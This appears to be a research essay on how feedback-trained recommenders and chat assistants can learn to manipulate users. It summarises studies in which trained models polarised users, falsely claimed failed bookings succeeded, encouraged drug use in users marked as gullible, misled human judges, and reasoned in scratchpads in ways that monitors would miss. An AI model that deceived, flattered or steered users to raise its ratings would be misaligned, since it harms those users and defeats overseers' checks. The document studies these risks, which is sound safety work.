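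Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user 30 left-wing items brings 12 expected clicks. Showing seven right-wing items first brings only 0.7 clicks, but it raises the user's probability of clicking left-wing items to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 recommendations then bring 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18, or 50% more. A myopic recommender would never show the right-wing items, because each one brings 0.3 fewer expected clicks at the time than a left-wing item would. Even a far-sighted recommender would stop polarising near the end of the 30 recommendations, when too few remained to make up for the lost clicks.

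Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender using Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.999$, and it behaved in much this way. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter showing a mix of left-wing and centrist items, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing items, despite their low click rate. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing items, which these users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they already preferred. It also used the same strategy on kinds of left- and right-wing users that had not appeared in training.

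Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Their definition compares the trained recommender with one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the first exploits user tampering. This comparison separates Russell's mechanism from the simpler explanation that extreme content gets clicks today, because content that gains only immediate clicks would be equally worth recommending in both cases. The centrists provided a partial version of this test, since the polarisation rule did not apply to them.

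A simple alternative earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck to the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that safer policies can do about as well, yet repeated training kept producing the tampering policy. However, ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the alternative accidentally polarised users too. Its score therefore does not show what a recommender that left users' preferences alone would have earned.

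The learning method also limits how far the result generalizes. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The experiment therefore shows that tampering increases reward in this environment and that a system can learn to do it through training, but not how easily the large neural networks in commercial recommenders would learn it with millions of items to choose from.

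### Short exposure on a copy of YouTube

Both simulations assume that preferences can shift in profitable ways, but they don't show whether real feeds change people. The largest short-term experiments found little effect on political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, people used a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. The "slanted" version recommended three videos that shared the previous video's political leaning and one that opposed it, while the "balanced" version recommended two of each. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about their views a week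 beforehand and again immediately afterwards.

Compared with the balanced version, the slanted recommendations led liberals to choose 6 percentage points more liberal videos and conservatives to choose 12 points fewer. But people clicking at random would also have shown a difference of about 12 points, because the slanted version offered more videos from one side. A change in clicks therefore doesn't by itself show that preferences changed. The formula that Carroll and colleagues used includes the share of each item type in the feed, so it can allow for this effect.

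Attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), only two comparisons between the versions showed a statistically significant difference. Both came from the same minimum-wage experiment, and the differences were small, at 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. They also found that whether the opening video was liberal or conservative had some effect on moderates, which makes it less likely that the measurements were too crude. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme changed attitudes no more than sequences that stayed the same.

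These results also give slight evidence against the polarisation rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. If opposing videos drove people further toward their own side, committed liberals and conservatives should have become more extreme with the balanced version, which contained more of those videos. The only significant difference in those groups was in the opposite direction.

Liu and colleagues defend the short exposure by noting that people in comparable persuasion experiments typically saw the material for less than two minutes, and that such experiments often find effects. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that one session of slanted recommendations radicalises a typical viewer, but they don't rule out slow change. If each session moved a viewer by 0.002, a tenth of the smallest difference the experiments could reliably detect, and these shifts accumulated, 50 sessions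 would add up to 0.1, twice the slanted version's largest effect. The shifts might instead fade between sessions, and a 23-minute experiment cannot distinguish the two cases.

The experiments also left out parts of the loop. The researchers set the slant themselves, so no recommender learned from participants' reactions. The recommendations did not draw on each person's viewing history, and the supply of videos was fixed, whereas creators on real platforms also adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of US politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Finally, a recommender could change someone's opinion about the minimum wage without changing their taste in videos, or the reverse.

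### Seven weeks on X

A longer experiment on a live platform did find political effects. In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

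Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative content and more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those accounts would stay in their feeds even if they went back to the chronological setting. This may explain why a large study during the 2020 US election found no effect on attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Its participants had already used the algorithm, and the accounts it had led them to follow stayed in their feeds.

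The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about a quarter of participants had used the chronological feed before, and they had opted out of the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education and other measured traits, but people who choose their own settings may react differently to an algorithm in ways the survey did not measure.

The changes in whom people followed are an example of auto-induced distribution shift in a real product, because those choices affect what later feeds contain. They do not show that X's algorithm responded to an incentive to change its users. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so a system that only promoted popular posts might have had the same effect. The experiment also found no change in partisanship or in hostility between supporters of the two parties, although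 Russell's argument suggests that users would become more extreme.

The simulations cannot fill this gap, because their designers built in preference shifts that benefit the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. Their results show that a recommender will tend to use such shifts if they exist and training can find them. The X experiment makes it more believable that they exist. Testing whether training can find them would require giving comparable groups of real users recommenders trained with short and long horizons, then tracking the users' preferences as well as their clicks. Neither the YouTube-style experiments nor the X experiment did this.

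### From choosing items to writing replies

A chat assistant has far more options than a recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system chose between three sources, and the one in the circle simulation chose between six mixes of content. Even a large platform can only rank existing items, whereas an assistant writes its own text, so training can produce whatever wording draws better reactions. This also makes the penalty on preference shifts harder to apply. There is no obvious way to estimate how a user's preferences would have developed naturally, because a random string of words isn't a usable reply in the way that a random selection of videos is a usable feed.

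An assistant can also talk to the user about the reaction itself. It can ask for a good rating, declare the problem solved, or excuse a mistake before the user decides whether to complain. It can also ask which part of the answer was unclear and explain that part better, but a log of good reactions would not distinguish those earned this way from those won by the other tactics.

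## Training on regenerations, thanks and corrections

Since 2023, several research groups have published methods that train chat systems on what users ordinarily do after a reply, without asking for a rating. Together, four of these methods use continued conversation, regeneration, thanks and corrections as labels. The methods differ widely in how much they can reward a reply for influencing the user, and the crudest label does not always create the strongest incentive to influence users.

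### Continuing and retrying on Chai

Chai is an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) took its labels from 50 million partial conversations on the app. One label was 1 if the user kept writing after a reply and 0 if the conversation ended. Another was 1 if the user did not ask for a regeneration and 0 if they did. A combined label was 1 only if both of these were 1. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict each label.

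They did not change the chatbot's parameters. For every message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted label. In a 30-day A/B test on new users, selecting for continued conversation made conversations 23.6% longer than no selection, and increased retention, the number of users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. Selecting against regeneration lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but increased retention by 24.7%. Selecting on the combined label increased length by 16.8% and retention by 30.3%. Conversation length is therefore a poor guide to whether people want to come back, even in an app meant for entertainment. It could be a worse guide in an assistant for work, where a long conversation may mean that the first few answers failed.

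A reply can earn the continuation label by ending on a cliffhanger or pleading with the user to stay. The regeneration label counts a reply as good even when the user closes the app in disgust, because they have not pressed the regenerate button. The combined label fixes this but still rewards cliffhangers. Factors other than the text also affect how long conversations last. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became about 3% shorter.

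Choosing among four replies limits how far such habits can spread. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's replies end on a cliffhanger and the reward model always prefers those. The share that users see rises only to $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, because most sets of four contain no cliffhanger. But Irvine and colleagues planned to alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. If each new chatbot learned to imitate the replies its predecessor had shown to users, the share would reach 56% in the second round of selection and 96% in the third.

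### Rewriting a reply to fit the correction

When a user regenerates a response, the company learns that they wanted something else, but not what. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried instead to learn from what users write. They had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% asked for the same thing again with a correction or more detail, and 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed thanks or praise, so messages with corrections or added detail were about twenty times as common.

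When a user corrects a reply, the method has the model rewrite it to take the correction into account. Training then raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. In one conversation, a user asked for a 2,000-word essay and complained that the result was too short. Training on the rewrite teaches the model to write a longer essay, whereas a label of −1 would only discourage the essay the user received.

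Jin and colleagues also summarised each user's preferences from past conversations and trained the model with that summary in its prompt. For requests without a correction, they sampled 64 replies and used an existing reward model, with the summary as input, to pick the best and the worst. This variant raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of reply quality, from 20.9% to 77.9%. But the same training with a reward model that didn't use the summary reached 77.0%, so the users' histories contributed almost nothing to that gain.

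The corrections themselves helped more. An AI judge, choosing as the user would, preferred the original model's replies to ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time. After the model trained on replies rewritten using the corrections, this rose to 52.0%. A comparison model trained on fresh replies written without the corrections reached 46.3%, so the text of the corrections accounts for about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain.

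In these experiments, the model could not influence the users. Jin and colleagues were training Llama, a Meta model, so they removed ChatGPT's replies from the logs, had Llama write substitutes, and kept the users' messages. A complaint about ChatGPT's essay became a correction to a Llama essay the user had never seen. Some of these corrections almost certainly did not fit the new replies, which may be one reason filtering mattered so much. Without a filter for low-quality examples, the gain on the judge's test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the users' messages, including harmful feedback and corrections that contradict the original request.

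They expect major gains from a closed loop, in which users would react to the model being trained. The wording of a reply could then affect whether users correct it. If the assistant flags the doubtful step in the calculation, the user may ask for a fix, and training teaches the correct working. If it cheerfully declares the problem solved instead, the user may never notice the mistake, which then stays. The method doesn't directly reward the cheerful wording. However, once the step is fixed, the rewrite no longer needs a warning, so training would also make warnings slightly less likely.

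### Scoring a reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues skip the rewrite. Once the follow-up arrives, they add it to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token, meaning each word or fragment, in the reply it has already given. If $x$ is the conversation, $o$ the follow-up and $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the reply, the signal for that token is

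$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training makes a token more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains that they had said YES or NO only. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the complaint the model gives "YES" a probability of 70% and the comma after it 60%. With the complaint in the prompt, "YES" rises to 90% and the comma falls to 3%. The signals are then $\log(0.9/0.7) \approx 0.25$ for the answer and $\log(0.03/0.6) \approx -3.0$ for the comma. Later words would probably change less, because once the comma is written, the model is likely to finish the sentence anyway. Training therefore keeps the correct answer and discourages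 the comma that led into the unwanted sentence. A single −1 for the whole reply would also have lowered the probability of "YES".

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained a lot of user feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and a 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, although the smaller model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. Older OpenAI models had written the replies in those conversations, so these models weren't trained on reactions to their own replies either.

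The researchers ran a loop with simulated users who had fixed tastes, such as a liking for short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed a user's taste, the model soon changed its style to match. So a few dozen reactions can change a model a good deal. But the simulated users commented only on their stated tastes, and the researchers told the judge to ignore factual accuracy, so the experiment could not have shown whether the answers became less correct.

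### What plain thanks would reinforce

A message that contains only thanks gives no instruction, so the effect depends on what the model infers from it. In a theoretical appendix, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model follows Bayes' rule. It then raises the probability of each possible reply in proportion to how likely that reply was to draw the observed follow-up. For a whole reply $y$, the signal becomes

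$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the chance of this follow-up after this reply, and the denominator is the average chance over all the replies the assistant might have given. A user's thanks therefore reinforce a reply only if that reply is more likely than average to receive thanks.

In the calculation example, 25% of users thanked the assistant for the cheerful version and 10% for the cautious one. If the assistant writes each version half the time, the average is 17.5%. The signal from a thank-you is then $\log(0.25/0.175) \approx 0.36$ for the cheerful version and $\log(0.10/0.175) \approx -0.56$ for the cautious one, so thanking the assistant for the cautious version would make it less likely in future. Even a fixed +1 for thanks would avoid this problem, because it would reinforce both versions.

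The assumption is too idealised to take literally. Users who complain that they wanted only YES or NO have usually just received a long answer. A strict Bayesian would therefore treat the complaint as evidence of a long answer and reinforce long answers, which is the opposite of what happens in the example. The actual prompt avoids this by telling the model to use the message as guidance. Plain thanks contains no guidance, so the model has to guess what sort of reply suits a grateful user, probably one that sounds friendly and complete. The effect would then be in the same direction as in the calculation, but it could be much smaller.

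Kleine Buening and colleagues report no test with misleading follow-ups, such as a false correction or thanks for a wrong answer. They acknowledge that the method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones. The nearest published test used follow-ups unrelated to the reply. For example, after the assistant had drafted an email, the user asked for 27 times 4. The signals were close to zero but sometimes weakly positive, especially for words the model had been unsure of, so a change of subject can count as weak approval. If 40% of messages are new requests, as in Jin and colleagues' count, these weak signals could add up, and a reply that persuades the user that the matter is settled would receive more of them.

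*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by splitting each follow-up into pieces. Some pieces name something that any correct answer needed, and these change the model's default behaviour. Others are optional refinements, which a separate add-on learns to apply only where they fit. The rest, about 38% of the pieces in real conversations, produce no update. Plain thanks belongs in this group because it doesn't name any property of the answer.

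On a benchmark with simulated feedback, this approach raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' method reached only 49.6. Training the updated model again on its own conversations brought a further gain. However, the simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97% of tasks, compared with about 50% in the real conversations. The approach also cannot correct a mistake that the user never mentions.

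### Thanks as a keyword

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses a much cruder label. Words such as "thanks" and "continue" in the user's next message score up to +1, and "incorrect" and "redo" score −1. A sharp change of topic reduces the score. A user who gives up and writes "thanks anyway" would presumably be counted as satisfied.

Yet the incentive is weak, because the chat model never changes. The system stores preferences the user has expressed, such as seeing every step in algebra, and adds the three most suitable to the prompt for each message. The scores adjust only a user profile, made up of two lists of 256 numbers that influence which preferences the system picks. One list lasts across sessions and the other resets each session. A good reaction moves both lists towards the preferences the system has just used.

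This system could learn to favour a user's stored request to skip the caveats, if answers without caveats drew more thanks from that user. But that user would have made the request, and other users' answers would not change. The system could not learn to add a cheerful closing line for everyone.

The lasting part of the profile also has little effect. After 60 sessions, its vector had an average length of 0.0033, which the system doubles before use. If a stored preference has a vector of length 1, the profile can shift its score by at most 0.007, while doubling the preference's odds takes a shift of about 0.7. The within-session list adapts faster and has more influence.

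The gains were modest too. With 60 simulated users, the system solved 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.3% for the same chat model without memory, though users had to write about 17% less. Hao and colleagues also had to shrink the rewards based on a rough guess at whether the choice of preferences or the chat model had caused the user's reaction. Without this correction, the profiles grew rapidly and drifted in the wrong direction.

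### What makes the incentive strong

| Method | Label | What the label changes | Whose replies drew the reactions | What could improve the label but not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Continuing, not regenerating | The choice among four replies | Chatbots on the same app | Cliffhangers, pleas to stay |
| Jin and colleagues | Text of corrections | The model's weights | ChatGPT | Nothing in the fixed data; hiding mistakes in a closed loop |
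| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Text of any follow-up | The model's weights | Older OpenAI models; the model itself in simulations | Sounding friendly and finished |
| Hao and colleagues | Keywords | One user's profile | The system itself, with simulated users | Favouring stored preferences that please the user |

Numerical labels are the easiest feedback to exploit by influencing users, because training rewards anything that raises the number. Meta has used such labels in products to reward heart reactions, and Cursor has used them to penalise its coding agent for follow-up messages that express dissatisfaction. Corrections are harder to exploit because users state what should change, but only users who notice a problem write them.

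Fixed data offer only limited protection when the label is a number. If earlier chatbots on Chai sometimes ended replies on cliffhangers, a reward model could learn from the old logs to score cliffhangers highly. Fixed logs only stop a system from discovering tricks that weren't in the old replies. Jin and colleagues' set-up was safer because the new model's replies had no connection to what users had written.

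Updating a user's profile instead of the model's weights limits how many people a bad lesson can affect. It could also make influence more precise, because a trick would have to work on only one person. This is less of a risk in Hao and colleagues' system, which can only choose among preferences the user has already expressed. A profile that could store any instruction that led the user to thank the assistant would be riskier.

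A closed loop can go wrong even if the assistant never learns to seek approval. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a very small language model shop for simulated customers. Each night, it trained on the attempts judged successful by a separate model that read only the customers' side of the exchange. When the customers were polite, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. Each of those runs had trained on one to three failures in which the customer thanked the assistant before leaving. In one of these failures, the assistant had bought nothing.

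Kongsilp then built a stricter judge that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks, four of five runs performed close to the level of runs trained on true outcomes. By day 60 they had lost most of their gains, even though few of the examples they learned from were failures. Clear approval was rare, so they had few examples to learn from, but Kongsilp does not settle what caused the decline.

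The stricter judge could not help when customers did not know whether the assistant had succeeded. In a customer-service simulation, customers could not see whether the assistant had changed a booking or an order. The judge identified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, training on these conversations reduced the share of test tasks that the larger of two models solved from 23% to 4%. Training on true successes also reduced the share, to 13%, so mistaken thanks explain only part of the fall.

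## Chatbots trained on the ratings of simulated users

A chatbot can learn to cause mistaken thanks like those Kongsilp's simulated customers gave. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models of that year on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to lie about failed bookings, encourage drug use and endorse extreme political views. Carroll had earlier worked on the circle simulation of recommender systems and the theory behind the example of Alice.

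The study's central concept is the gameable user, someone whose positive feedback a chatbot can get through harmful behavior. Examples include a person who rates a chatbot highly for approving of a relapse and one who thanks it for a booking that doesn't exist.

### The training loop

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful advice. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 openings, each with a different user's situation and first message. Training then repeated this cycle:

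1. The chatbot holds one conversation from each of a fresh batch of openings, usually 160 per environment. It replies once in some settings and twice in others.
2. A feedback model, which has instructions about what the user wants, predicts how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10. In most settings this is also Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
3. The researchers average the ratings within each conversation. They label the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, to stand in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
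4. Training makes the chatbot's replies in the good conversations more probable and those in the bad conversations less probable.
5. The updated chatbot starts the next round. The cycle continues until ratings stop rising.

The update in step 4 uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples. It can therefore use ordinary thumbs ratings, which don't compare replies to the same prompt. In an earlier version of the loop, the model was trained only to imitate the best conversations. This gave similar results, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

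The chatbot finds new tactics only by chance, but step 3 amplifies those that earn high ratings. If 1% of conversations contain an unusual tactic, and all of them are in the best-rated sixteenth, the tactic appears in 16% of the good examples. The updated chatbot then uses it more often, so there are more instances to select in the next round. In the experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

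### Telling users what they want to hear

In the therapy-talk setting, users of a therapy app describe a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft, and gameable users give high ratings to encouragement. After training, the chatbot encouraged these users and stopped mentioning the consequences. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medicines from work to buy lottery tickets, the chatbot praised the idea as a kind of loan.

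In political-questions, users from four political camps ask about contested topics and prefer answers that match their ideology. The original model already tended to agree with them, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views.

These users at least got the approval they wanted. In the other two settings, the chatbot raised its ratings by changing what users believed about its work or what they did next.

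### The booking assistant

In booking-assistance, a user asks for a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which always returns an error that the user cannot see. If the chatbot mentions the error, it tends to get a low rating, because the feedback model's instructions state that the user doesn't like errors.

In training, the chatbot learned several ways to avoid mentioning that the booking had failed. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

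A false claim of success doesn't fix the booking, so it raises the rating only by making the user believe the booking went through. Talking users out of a trip changes what they want, so they no longer have a reason to complain that the booking failed.

The set-up made it easy for the chatbot to discover that it could hide errors. Its instructions stated that users could not see errors and would not know about one unless the chatbot mentioned it. But the instructions also forbade giving ticket details unless the tool had worked, so inventing them was a violation. A real traveller would discover the lie by the time they reached the airport, but a rating collected during the conversation comes too early to reflect that. A label based on whether the booking existed the next day would remove the reward for lying, though perhaps not the reward for talking people out of booking.

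### Advice that changes what the user does

In action-advice, users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, gambling or skipping their medication. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates the probability that the user goes ahead, and the simulation picks the user's decision at random using that probability. The user then tells the chatbot what they decided and how it felt, and the chatbot replies again. Users who took the risk have a good experience, and the feedback model's instructions specify that users rate replies according to how they feel.

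The rating of the second reply therefore depends partly on whether the user goes ahead, which the first reply influences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users who go ahead rate the second reply 8 and those who don't rate it 6. After a balanced first reply, 30% go ahead, so the second reply averages 6.6. After a first reply that leaves out the dangers, 80% go ahead, so the second reply averages 7.6. If users rate both versions of the first reply 7, the conversation averages 6.8 with the balanced version and 7.3 with the other, so training favours leaving out the dangers.

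The trained chatbot learned to omit negative consequences, and a much larger share of users took the harmful action. This resembles the recommender that polarised users first and got clicks from them later, except that here the delay is a single exchange. Both replies in a conversation receive the same label, so the first is rewarded for the user's later mood. If each reply were rewarded separately, the chatbot in this example would have no incentive to influence that mood through its first reply.

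Williams and colleagues acknowledge that harmful choices led to better ratings unrealistically often. They also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two. The study therefore provides little evidence about slower influence, such as changes in a user's habits over months.

### Targeting a small minority

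In the first experiments, the researchers assumed that all users were gameable. This is plausible for failed bookings, since no user can see the tool, but not for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups and gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The feedback model's instructions also differed between the groups. For example, gameable users wanted approval for overspending, while the others wanted the chatbot to tell them not to.

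Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to treat them harmfully while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The gameable users fared about as badly as when they made up a much larger share. In a demonstration, the researchers gave a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users two versions of a man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier, changing only the notes on his character. The chatbot urged the version described as dependent to take methamphetamine and suggested exercise or meditation to the other.

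In a blog post of the same title, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share of the training data. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training text mentions the city. Similarly, it can learn to treat a rare type of user differently if it sees enough such users and can distinguish them from others.

The chatbot's ability to tell gameable users from the others depends on the clues it gets. The researchers tried several variants in which half the users were gameable. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another, conversations with both groups opened identically, so the chatbot could tell the users apart only from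 what they wrote afterwards. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Those mistakes would lower the average rating more if gameable users were rare. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers another user's. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a slight hint is enough. If 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the chatbot needs a clue more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The character notes supplied such a clue in the 2% experiment. Ordinary messages are less certain to do so, although an assistant with a memory feature may also store notes about its users.

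### What tests and written reasoning missed

Problematic behaviour also rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest (27 billion parameters), even though the researchers tuned these models' training less carefully than Llama's.

The change was barely visible on standard tests. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. The first measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the second measures whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. They also used a toxicity test in which a model completes unfinished sentences. Scores rose slightly for some models trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users, scores were the same as before training.

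The behaviour carried over to new topics and sometimes to other settings, as when a model trained on action-advice also lied about bookings, so the test results weren't due to it being confined to the training examples. A likelier explanation is that nothing in the test prompts marks the user as gameable. A reader of the blog post suggested adding that information to the tests, and one of the researchers guessed that the scores would then be much worse. A company could run such tests cheaply with the notes its assistant already stores.

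The researchers also asked trained models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. In these scratchpads, the models almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, the notes described thousands of doctors as certain that the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model still usually recommended it, and advised against it in only one of 20 attempts. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it doesn't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But a monitor looking for openly hostile plans would miss most of these cases.

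### Safety data and a second model as a filter

Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into every round of training, using two public collections of judgements about harmful and harmless replies. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but had little effect in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The safety data did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company relying on those scores might have thought it had fixed the problem.

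Filtering by a second model worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation, and the researchers excluded those it judged harmful from the good examples. They tried giving it a short instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour and stopped the booking assistant from learning to falsely claim success, but no version was clearly best. In some settings, subtler forms of steering remained.

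The filter's failure in therapy-talk and political-questions is more surprising, because there it detected most of the harm. The conversations that passed were much milder than the chatbot's average output, yet the chatbot still became harmful. Among the replies that passed, slightly encouraging ones earned better ratings than neutral ones, and training on that difference made the chatbot more encouraging than any of its good examples. The filter then rejected more and more conversations, and eventually almost all of those in therapy-talk, but rejecting them did not correct the chatbot.

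Companies could also run the filter on replies before users see them, which would have blocked most of the harm in these two settings. A more capable filter might help where GPT-4o-mini missed harm. But it would not by itself stop a model from extrapolating, because mild replies can pass any reasonable filter and still receive different ratings.

Changing the reward may work better. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding models only for how far they shifted people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. Persuasion and alignment both improved with a combination of explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded. Someone has to specify which kinds of influence such a reward treats as acceptable, because a thumbs rating alone does not contain that information.

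### Whether real users are gameable

The researchers instructed the feedback model to favour approval, agreement or the absence of errors, so replies with those features got high ratings. A sceptic could object that they built the result into the simulation. The simulation does not measure how many real people rate replies this way, but it shows how readily a safety-trained model learns to exploit such ratings, and how hard this can be to detect or prevent.

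Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of gameable users is enough. They expect such users to exist because people like validation, rate replies before any long-term harm appears, cannot see everything a chatbot does, and sometimes give misleading feedback on purpose. They did not test real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining the models would have been very expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on the 2% experiment, in which the clues were unusually clear.

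*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on human judgement. The researchers recruited 35 people on Upwork, a freelance platform, to judge answers about long passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge code. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more when they were right. The researchers compared models of about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. In one version, the reward model was trained on real users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people submit their own prompts and choose the better of two replies.

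| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages: people's judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Code: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. For the last two columns, Wen and colleagues counted only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase is not due to easier questions. The judges put in no less effort with the trained models, and most made more errors. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. Models rewarded for actual correctness instead misled people far less.

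This is strong evidence that training on imperfect approval can produce replies that mislead real people. But it concerns factual errors, and the models had no information about individual judges, so it doesn't show whether such training teaches models to target particular users. Williams and colleagues consider it a conservative estimate, since a chatbot usually has more information about its user than about a hired judge. That seems right for flattery but is less clear for code, because a user who depends on a program may discover a fault that someone with ten minutes to check it would miss.

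### How Claude users rated harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked at ratings from real users. It used AI classifiers to find Claude conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over their personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that secret agents were following them. In others, it wrote the exact messages for a user to send to a partner.

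Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types of influence. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it wasn't simply the result of people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs during the conversation. They were well below average when there were signs that users had already acted, or made a moral judgement, against their own values. These users often expressed regret. People seem to rate harmful conversations highly unless they notice the harm, much like the simulated travellers who believed they had a booking.

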